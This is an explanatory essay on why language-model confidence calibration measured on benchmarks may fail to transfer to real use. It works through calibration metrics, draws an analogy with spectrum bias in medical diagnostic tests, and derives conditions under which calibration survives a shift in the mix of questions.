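# Why confidence calibration measured on benchmarks may not transfer to real use

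## Confidence scores, calibration and the population question

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can give each answer a confidence score, which should equal the probability that the answer is correct. The model is well calibrated if its scores match how often its answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a software company wants to use such a model to reply to its customers. Its engineers test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and find it well calibrated at every level of confidence. They decide to send draft replies with a confidence of 90% or more straight to the customer and pass every other question to a human agent. Based on the benchmark, they expect at most one in ten automatic replies to be wrong.

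But customers don't ask benchmark questions. They describe half of a fault, mention a feature that changed last week, or dispute a bill that was never public. If only 70% of the high-confidence replies to such questions are correct, the other 30% reach customers uncorrected, because the rule sends them without human review. The benchmark result is still true, but the company needed a result for its customers' questions. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which questions the model was tested on.

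### Where the number comes from

Researchers obtain confidence scores in three common ways, and the choice matters more than the shared name suggests.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This works with any model that produces text, even if the vendor hides its internal probabilities. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models to answer multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. They told the models that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. Scores obtained this way tend to be coarse. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that models favour multiples of five.

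Token probabilities avoid the need to ask. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question the researcher reads the probabilities of the four option letters, rescales them to sum to one and takes the largest:

$$c = \frac{\max_k p_k}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

For a free-text answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. This product is tiny for long answers, so researchers often use $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ instead. But this number partly reflects how predictable the wording is, and a true statement can have unusual wording. Terranova and colleagues found that letter probabilities were the best calibrated of their methods on multiple-choice questions, but token probabilities were no longer the best once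 they removed the options and let the models answer freely. Researchers can avoid scoring the wording by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability of the token "True", as *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does.

The remaining method is to measure agreement among repeated samples. The researcher asks the model the same question, say, ten times, and if seven of the ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7. This requires ten answers instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake all ten times gets a confidence of 1.

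Researchers have not settled which of these methods is best calibrated. Across 23 open models, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, followed by agreement and then stated numbers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached conflicting conclusions, and shows that the best-calibrated method can change with the measurement procedure even when the answers stay the same. In Terranova and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, worsened the calibration of token probabilities and agreement but improved that of stated confidence. A calibration result for one kind of score therefore does not carry over to another, even for the same model and questions. A field labelled "confidence" may not even be a probability of being correct,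 as *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) found for one vendor's output.

### One response or the whole question

Most language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore separate confidence in a single response from the model's expected accuracy on a question,

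$$\mu(x) = P(\text{a new response to question } x \text{ is correct}),$$

which they estimate by drawing 100 responses to each question and counting the correct ones.

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, its expected accuracy $\mu$ on that question is 0.6, and a score of 0.6 estimates it perfectly. But any single response is either right or wrong, so an ideal judge of that response would give it 1 or 0. Yang and colleagues prove that if a score depends only on the question, its average squared error against single responses exceeds its squared error against $\mu$ by exactly $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is 0.24 here. Refining such a score cannot remove this part of the error, because it comes from the randomness of the responses.

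The company's rule concerns one draft reply, so the relevant measure is confidence in the response. To decide before drafting which questions to give the model, the company would need the expected accuracy instead.

### Measuring calibration

Let $c_i$ be the confidence of the $i$-th of $n$ answers, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that $P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$ for every confidence level $p$ that occurs. The simplest summary of a departure from it is overconfidence, the mean confidence minus the accuracy:

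$$O = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)$$

A negative value is underconfidence. Because the differences carry signs, too much confidence in one place can cancel too little in another. The expected calibration error (ECE) limits the cancelling. It sorts the answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

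$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Its value depends on where the analyst draws the bins. The Brier score needs no bins:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so it does not measure either one separately.

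AUROC measures the separation alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

Here $c^+$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^-$ is the confidence of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Medical papers call this quantity the c-statistic. It is the usual measure of failure prediction, which means using confidence to tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones.

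The following ten answers, six of them correct, carry scores from three invented methods.

| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | yes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 4 | no | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 5 | yes | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 6 | yes | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 7 | yes | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 8 | no | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
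| 9 | no | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 10 | no | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Score A fills three bins. Of the four answers at 0.90, three are correct, a gap of 0.15. Both answers at 0.70 are correct, a gap of 0.30, and one of the four at 0.40 is correct, a gap of 0.15 again. So

$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.18.$$

For AUROC, pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. Each right answer at 0.90 has higher confidence than three wrong answers and ties with one, which gives 3.5 points, or 10.5 for all three. The two right answers at 0.70 each have higher confidence than three wrong answers, for 6 points in total, and the right answer at 0.40 ties with three, for 1.5. The total is 18 points out of 24, or 0.75.

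| | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.186 | 0.75 |
| Score B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.291 | 1.00 |
| Score C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Score B ranks every right answer above every wrong one but is badly calibrated, because it gives wrong answers 85% confidence. Score C is useless for deciding which replies a person should check, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, and they consider ranking less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems too harsh for the company's purposes, since its 90% rule would send out exactly the six correct replies with Score B. But an 80% rule would send out all ten, and Score B's AUROC doesn't show which rule to choose.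 Some authors also use "calibration" to mean ranking, as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) does openly, so it helps to check which property a paper means.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' results, GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered about 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's ECE was 0.078 and Claude's was 0.141.

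Calibration can be calculated from ten answers, but ten are too few to show how well calibrated a model is. Of five well-known benchmarks that *The Verification Tax* (2026) examined, only the largest, with 14,042 questions, was big enough for reliable comparisons of calibration.

### The population behind the number

Calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the score. Score C, a constant 0.60, is calibrated only because six of the ten answers happen to be correct. If the model got four right on ten harder questions, the same score would be overconfident by 0.20, although the model and the method had not changed.

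The target population is the set that matters to the company. It consists of the questions the deployed model will receive, in the proportions it will receive them. A set's question mix is the distribution of difficulty and type among its questions. Difficulty here means how likely a specified model or group of people is to answer a question wrongly. The definition has to specify who is answering because a product of two square roots may be easy for a model but hard for a person who has one minute to work it out.

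If type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the questions and the model's overconfidence on that type is $O_k$, its overall overconfidence is $O = \sum_k \pi_k O_k$. Suppose the company's model is overconfident by 0.02 on how-to questions and by 0.25 on questions about accounts. A benchmark with nine how-to questions for every account question gives an overall figure of about 0.04, which looks harmless. If 60% of customers ask about their accounts and the rest ask how-to questions, the figure is about 0.16.

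Benchmark designers choose the share of each question type for their own reasons. *Confidence Bench* has 50 questions in each of four categories. One category covers facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The worst-calibrated model tested was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts. Equal shares make sense for what ffrench-Constant and colleagues call a targeted stress test, but there is no reason to expect the same shares in real customer traffic.

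Calibration differs between existing question sets, sometimes by a lot. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of their models on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions. But on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. The model in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* had an ECE of at most 0.057 on four question sets, but 0.168 and 0.193 on two others. Those two sets are small, so some of the difference may be noise. Yang and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3-8B how likely it was to answer each question correctly. The mean squared error between its estimates and its expected accuracy was 0.046 on school mathematics problems and 0.467 on a set of hard factual questions. Random numbers would have scored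 0.311 on the factual questions. The question sets in these comparisons differ in both subject and difficulty, and sometimes in format, so the results show that calibration varies with the questions but don't isolate the cause.

Medical diagnostic tests have a similar problem, because their measured accuracy depends on which patients the researchers include. Medical researchers use the term "spectrum bias" for the error of applying a result from one group of patients to a different group.

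### How seldom benchmarks report calibration

A company that looks for published calibration figures will often find none, for any population. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included them. They present the nine reports as an illustration, not a full survey. They add that calibration could be measured on most benchmarks, because graders already mark each answer right or wrong and the evaluator can ask the model for a confidence score.

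Benchmark scoring rules give developers little reason to report more than accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, so a model gains nothing by admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Some developers do publish more than accuracy. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 did and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Abstention counts are useful, but they don't show how far to trust the answers a model does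 give.

Benchmark authors also do not always choose their questions with a population in mind. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using questions that were easy to obtain. *EvalSafetyGap* urges authors to state which population a score is meant to describe.

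Studies of language models in health care, where a wrong answer can injure someone, also rarely measure calibration on data from real use. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites a review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 studies of language models on medical tasks, in which 5% of the studies used data from real patient care and 1.2% assessed calibration. That 1.2% is about six studies, so at most six can have measured calibration on real patients' data.

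## How the mix of patients changes the measured accuracy of a medical test

A blood test can appear very accurate in the hospital where researchers developed it but perform poorly in a family practice, although the chemistry is identical. Doctors faced this problem long before anyone measured the calibration of a language model.

Doctors describe a test's accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the probability that a person with the disease tests positive, and specificity is the probability that a person without it tests negative. Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, traces both terms to a 1947 paper by Yerushalmy. Neither number tells a patient with a positive result how likely she is to have the disease. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it also depends on the prevalence $\pi$, the share of the tested people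 who have the disease:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{Se}\,\pi}{\text{Se}\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)}$$

Here Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. If both are 90% and half of the patients have the disease, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 90%. If only 1% have it, the PPV falls to about 8%, because the false positives from the many healthy people outnumber the true positives. The negative predictive value is the probability that a person with a negative result does not have the disease.

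Doctors often do this calculation with likelihood ratios, which compare how often a result occurs in people with and without the disease:

$$\text{LR}^+ = \frac{\text{Se}}{1-\text{Sp}}, \qquad \text{LR}^- = \frac{1-\text{Se}}{\text{Sp}}$$

Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the ratio for the result gives the odds after it.

### The belief that sensitivity and specificity are fixed

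Predictive values change with prevalence, but many doctors were taught that sensitivity and specificity are fixed properties of the test. Researchers calculate sensitivity only among people with the disease, so adding more healthy people to a study can't change it. They calculate specificity only among people without the disease, so adding more sick people can't change that either. A recent tutorial, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, still calls the two "inherently stable measures of test performance", though it notes in parentheses that population factors can make them vary.

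On this view, a laboratory could measure a test once, on any convenient group of sick and healthy people, and each doctor could then supply the local prevalence. Vecchio (1966) wrote that researchers customarily tried new tests in this way, on people with an indisputable diagnosis and on normal people with no known risk factors.

The argument holds only if the sick people in one place resemble the sick people in another. Suppose that a share $w_s$ of the people with a disease are at stage $s$, and that the test detects a share $\text{Se}_s$ of them. Then

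$$\text{Se} = \sum_s w_s\,\text{Se}_s,$$

which is the same kind of weighted average as overconfidence across question types. A test that detects 95% of advanced cancers and 50% of early ones has a sensitivity of 86% in a hospital where 80% of the cancers are advanced. In a screening programme where 20% are advanced, its sensitivity is 59%. Specificity is likewise an average over the people without the disease, and some of them have other illnesses that can produce a positive result. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, objects that studies tend to publish such averages over broad populations, when a doctor usually needs the figure for the patient's own subgroup.

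Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why so many tests had looked promising at first but later proved worthless. They found that researchers could get falsely high accuracy figures if they studied too narrow a range of patients, with or without the disease, or if they did not keep the reading of the test independent of the diagnosis.

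A blood test for colorectal cancer had the first problem. In *How to Use an Article About a Diagnostic Test*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett report that researchers found raised levels of carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood, in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer, and much lower levels in normal people. When later researchers tried the test on patients with earlier cancers and patients with other gut disorders, its accuracy "plummeted". Doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening, and kept it only for monitoring patients with known cancer.

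Ransohoff and Feinstein treated spectrum and bias as separate problems. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, they never used the phrase "spectrum bias", but their article led others to coin it. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?*, proposed "spectrum effect" instead and recommended separate estimates for each subgroup as far as the sample size allows. Both terms are useful if "effect" refers to the real difference between groups and "bias" to the error of applying one group's result to another. For example, a sensitivity of 95% in advanced cancer is correct for advanced cancer, but applying it to early cancer is an error.

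### Patients near the threshold

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the effect with a simulation. Each simulated person has a true value $X$, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if $X$ is at least 7. The test measures $X$ with some error. A person whose true value is 12 will almost certainly test positive, but a person at 7.1 may easily test negative. The test's accuracy therefore depends on how many people have values close to 7.

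In one simulated population, the values form a single bell curve. In another, they form two separate humps, as they might if researchers recruited sick people from a hospital and healthy people from the community. When 20% of people have the disease, sensitivity is 85% and specificity is 95% in the first population, compared with 98% and 99% in the second. Correcting for prevalence would not remove this difference, because both populations have the same prevalence. AUROC also rises when the values of sick and healthy people lie further apart.

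Prevalence can still be a clue to the mix of patients. If the whole bell curve moves down, fewer people have the disease, and a larger share of those who do are close to the threshold. Sensitivity then falls and specificity rises. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), about a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. What stays stable when the mix changes also depends on whether the patients' characteristics cause the disease or result from it.

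### Sick patients and healthy volunteers

The design that Vecchio called customary leaves out most of the people near the threshold. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe its two groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Sensitivity rises because severe cases are easier to detect. Healthy volunteers are also less likely to get a false positive than patients with similar symptoms from another cause, which raises specificity. They add that researchers still typically use this design for the first validation of deep learning systems that read medical images.

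Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated how much the design matters. They analysed 184 studies of 218 tests and measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{LR}^+}{\text{LR}^-} = \frac{\text{Se}}{1-\text{Se}} \times \frac{\text{Sp}}{1-\text{Sp}}$$

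Studies that compared a diseased group with a separate control group had a diagnostic odds ratio 3.0 times as high as studies of a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A threefold difference in this ratio can reflect a much smaller difference in accuracy. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16, and raising both figures to a little over 87% triples it.

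Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis with 487 studies from other meta-analyses. They estimated an even higher inflation factor, 4.9, for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies used that design and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. The overestimate was large for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Other designs with separate controls showed almost no inflation on average (1.1), again with a wide interval. Lijmer's factor of three is therefore a poor correction for any particular test.

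Results for single diseases vary as well. In *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection*, tests for one type of antibody, IgM, had a pooled sensitivity of 93.1% in studies with separate controls and 83.2% in the other studies. For another type, IgG, sensitivity hardly differed between the two groups. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis of a genetic test for tuberculosis of the spine, found no material change in accuracy after leaving out four studies with separate controls. But only five studies remained, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could have missed a sizeable effect.

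Selection can also make a test look worse. Rutjes and colleagues found that studies of patients whom doctors had referred for the test had about half the diagnostic odds ratio of studies that chose patients by their symptoms. They suggest that patients who very probably have the disease may skip the test and that doctors never order it for those who very probably don't, which leaves the doubtful cases.

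Usher-Smith and colleagues show the practical consequence with a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. About 10% of his patients have a bacterial infection, and he uses this correct prevalence in both of the calculations that follow. One report compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. From these figures, he would expect 97 true positives and 27 false positives among 1,000 patients, a PPV of 78%. A second report, from the general population, gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. He would then expect 72 true positives and 72 false positives, so only half of the positive results would be correct.

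### A smear test in two settings

The examples so far are either simulated or compare different studies, which may differ in more than their patients. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) examined one test, the conventional smear for cervical cancer and its precursors, within one study of 1,781 women. Some had come for routine screening, and others had come to a referral clinic because earlier smears were abnormal. Every woman also had her cervix examined under magnification, with a biopsy if the examination showed anything abnormal. This rules out verification bias, the distortion that arises when researchers confirm only some of the test results.

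| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Prevalence of disease | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 12.3 | 2.3 |

These figures show how large the error can be when a doctor uses a likelihood ratio measured in the other setting. In the referral clinic, a woman with a positive smear had about a 79% chance of disease, but combining the clinic's prevalence with the likelihood ratio from screening would have given 95%. The opposite mistake produces a larger error. A positive smear at screening meant about a 41% chance of disease, but combining the screening prevalence with the clinic's likelihood ratio would have given 12%.

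Some of the difference came from how pathologists read the smears. In the routine reading, they could know the woman's history. Two pathologists also read each smear without that information and settled any disagreements. In the referral clinic, specificity was 77% with this second reading, compared with 60% in the routine one, and sensitivity was 89%, compared with 93%. Pathologists who knew that a woman had earlier abnormal smears were probably quicker to call the new one abnormal, which is the second of Ransohoff and Feinstein's problems.

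Elie and Coste use "spectrum bias" more narrowly than above. They call a difference in sensitivity or specificity a spectrum effect, and call it bias only if the likelihood ratios, which determine the probability of disease after the test, also differ. They fitted regression models to see which characteristics had independent effects. For the routine reading, the likelihood ratios varied with the setting and with infection by human papillomavirus, the virus that causes cervical cancer. Age changed sensitivity and specificity but had no significant effect on the ratios. For the blind reading, the ratios varied with the virus and age but not with the setting.

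The distinction between effect and bias cannot be absolute for a test with only two results. The two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so if sensitivity or specificity changes, at least one ratio must change too. A finding of "effect without bias" means that the ratios changed too little for the study to detect.

### Removing the borderline samples

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, came closest to a controlled experiment. Manufacturers had checked early coronavirus antibody tests on blood from patients with confirmed, often severe infections and on blood taken before the pandemic. The study instead used 856 samples from randomly selected residents of a German county, weighted to represent all 4,185 participants with complete results. Its reference standard was how well each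 sample neutralised the virus's spike protein.

They then removed the 241 samples with intermediate neutralisation values and recalculated everything. They had fixed the exclusion rule in advance and ran the analysis only once. The remaining samples and their test results were unchanged, so only the mix was different.

| Test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, borderline samples removed |
|---|---|---|
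| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| The researchers' own IgG test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |

Specificity hardly changed. Without the borderline samples, the figures were close to those the manufacturers published. Removing these samples also narrowed the gap between the best and worst tests from 12 percentage points to 4. The two Roche tests swapped ranks, though by a margin too small to mean much.

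### The same infection in Portugal and Mozambique

Careful researchers can get different sensitivities for the same test without removing any difficult cases. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) studied stomach biopsies from 106 Portuguese shipyard workers and 102 Mozambican hospital outpatients, all with indigestion. The same experienced pathologists examined the biopsies under the microscope for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach, and a genetic test served as the reference standard.

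The pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of the 104 infected Portuguese patients, a sensitivity of 96.2%, but in only 63 of the 95 infected Mozambicans, or 66.3%. Prevalence can't explain the gap, since the genetic test found infection in more than 90% of both groups. Lunet and colleagues think the Mozambicans had fewer bacteria in their stomachs, which makes an infection easier to miss. Among patients who tested positive by both methods, 20.6% of the Mozambicans had a light infection, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese. This comparison leaves out the infections the pathologists missed, so it probably understates the difference.

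The evidence is weaker than in the antibody study, because the two groups differed in many ways and the laboratories prepared the DNA differently. But earlier treatment does not seem to explain the difference in sensitivity, which was still about 64% in Mozambique when the researchers excluded patients who reported earlier treatment.

### From patients to answers

A company that uses a confidence threshold to catch wrong answers is running a diagnostic test on them. The medical terms translate as follows.

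| Medical test | Confidence score |
|---|---|
| Patient | Question, together with the model's answer |
| Disease | Wrong answer |
| Positive test result | Confidence below the threshold |
| Severity of the disease | How obvious the error is |
| Prevalence | Error rate |
| Sensitivity | Share of wrong answers that fall below the threshold |
| Specificity | Share of right answers that reach the threshold |
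| Negative predictive value | Accuracy of the answers that reach the threshold |

The software company's 90% rule relies on the last row, which its engineers took from a benchmark. Correcting for a higher error rate among customers' questions would help, but would not be enough if those questions also led to errors harder to spot.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, a thermometer doesn't cause the fever it measures, but a language model produces both the error and the confidence score. If a model has learned the wrong price for a product, the same false information makes its answer wrong and its confidence high. Second, a more advanced disease is usually easier to detect, but a model's error can be obvious to a customer and still come with 99% confidence, so "obvious" in the table has to mean obvious to the model.

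A question's difficulty also depends on the model, whereas the choice of test doesn't affect whether a patient has a tumour. Two models that answer the same benchmark get different questions wrong, so comparing their confidence scores is like comparing two blood tests on different patients. One model's answers to the same question also vary, so the table matches a patient to a question together with its answer. When the vendor updates the model, the error rate, the kinds of error and the confidence score can all change at once, even if customers keep asking the same questions.

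## When calibration survives a change in the mix of questions

Suppose the software company keeps the same model, prompt and method of producing confidence scores, and the only difference is that its customers ask a different mix of questions from the benchmark's. Whether answers given 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time depends on how accuracy varies among the questions that get that score.

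### Accuracy at one confidence level

Divide the questions into difficulty levels $d$. Among the answers with confidence $c$ in the target population $T$, a share $P_T(d \mid c)$ belongs to questions at level $d$, and a fraction $P(\text{correct} \mid c, d)$ of those answers is right. Adding up the levels gives the accuracy at that confidence:

$$P_T(\text{correct} \mid c) = \sum_d P(\text{correct} \mid c, d)\, P_T(d \mid c)$$

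The same equation holds for the benchmark, with the benchmark's shares. It is a weighted average, like the one for a cancer test's sensitivity across stages, and it also works with topics or languages in place of difficulty. Only the weights have the subscript $T$, because we assume that answers with the same confidence and difficulty are equally accurate in both populations.

If accuracy at confidence $c$ is the same for every difficulty level, calibration transfers to any mix of those levels. If accuracy varies with difficulty, a change in the mix will usually change the overall accuracy at $c$. Overall accuracy can still stay the same by chance, for example if the gains from extra easy questions exactly offset the losses from extra hard ones.

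The weights depend on both the mix of questions and the model's scores. If $\pi_d$ is the share of all questions at level $d$, and $P(c \mid d)$ is the share of those questions that the model answers with confidence $c$, then

$$P_T(d \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid d)\,\pi_d}{\sum_{d'} P(c \mid d')\,\pi_{d'}}.$$

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose that answers with 90% confidence are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 75% of the time on hard ones.

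| Share of easy questions among these answers | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 75% = 94% | −0.04 |
| 75% (benchmark) | 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75% = 90% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 75% = 80% | 0.10 |

If the model gives every answer 90% confidence, its ECE on the benchmark is zero. But it is underconfident by 0.05 on the easy questions and overconfident by 0.15 on the hard ones. These errors cancel because the benchmark has three times as many easy questions as hard ones. They don't affect ECE because it averages within each bin before taking the absolute gap. Narrower bins or a larger benchmark wouldn't help. When only 25% of the questions are easy, the ECE is 0.10 and one in five automatic replies is wrong, twice as many as the company expected.

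The table's shares are of answers given with 90% confidence, not of all questions. A model that lowers its confidence on hard questions is partly protected against a change in the mix. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to 60% of easy questions but only 20% of hard ones. If a benchmark has equal numbers of each, 75% of the answers at 90% are to easy questions, as before. If only a quarter of customers' questions are easy, half of the answers at 90% are still to easy questions, and accuracy on those answers at 90% falls to 85% instead of 80%.

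Similar errors occur in practice. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied Qwen3-8B on computer-security questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, after adjusting the model's confidence scores to match accuracy within each topic. Answers with 70% to 80% confidence had a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, compared with 90.6% for the remaining 53 answers. Mean confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 75.6% and 76.4% respectively.

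These figures imply that the less accurate group had about 34 answers, so its accuracy is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 17 percentage points. Even 17 points higher, it would be well below 76%. If such answers made up 80% of this confidence range instead of about 39%, accuracy in the range would fall to about 58%.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a similar pattern across nationalities in an earlier study, *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024). They asked the open model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers. Confidence was close to accuracy overall, but while calibration was satisfactory for American and French people, it was very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

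The statistical name for the hidden error is grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, illustrate it with a calibrated model that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, when everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup does. The expected Brier score is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

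Calibration loss is the mean squared gap between each score and the accuracy at that score. Grouping loss is the mean squared gap between that accuracy and each question's own chance of a correct answer. Irreducible loss comes from the randomness that remains even if the score equals that chance. If every easy question in the example has a 95% chance of a correct answer and every hard one has a 75% chance, the benchmark's Brier score is

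$$0.09 = 0 + 0.0075 + 0.0825.$$

Replacing the single 90% with the right number for each question would therefore improve the Brier score only from 0.09 to 0.0825. An evaluator could easily dismiss such a small improvement, even though the error it corrects can double the rate of wrong replies.

### When the mix does not matter

Two populations can differ greatly and still give the same accuracy at every confidence level. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove exactly when this happens, provided that each input keeps its own chance of a correct answer. For a language model, that chance is the question's expected accuracy $\mu(x)$. Write $B$ for the benchmark. Accuracy at confidence $c$ is the same in both populations if and only if

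$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_B(x \mid c)}[\mu(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_T(x \mid c)}[\mu(x)].$$

In words, the questions that get confidence $c$ must have the same average chance of a correct answer in both populations, though the questions themselves can differ.

In Dong and colleagues' example, the input is a number $x$, the true probability is $1 - 0.5|x|$ and the score is $1 - 0.25x^2$. Most inputs are near −0.5 in one population and near 0.5 in the other. A score of 0.75 can come from $x = -1$ or $x = 1$, but the true probability is 0.5 in both cases, so the score corresponds to the same probability in both populations. Discarding the sign of $x$ is harmless because the sign does not affect the true probability. Similarly, a confidence score need not depend on whether a customer begins with "hello", but it must depend on whether the question concerns a bill that the model has never seen.

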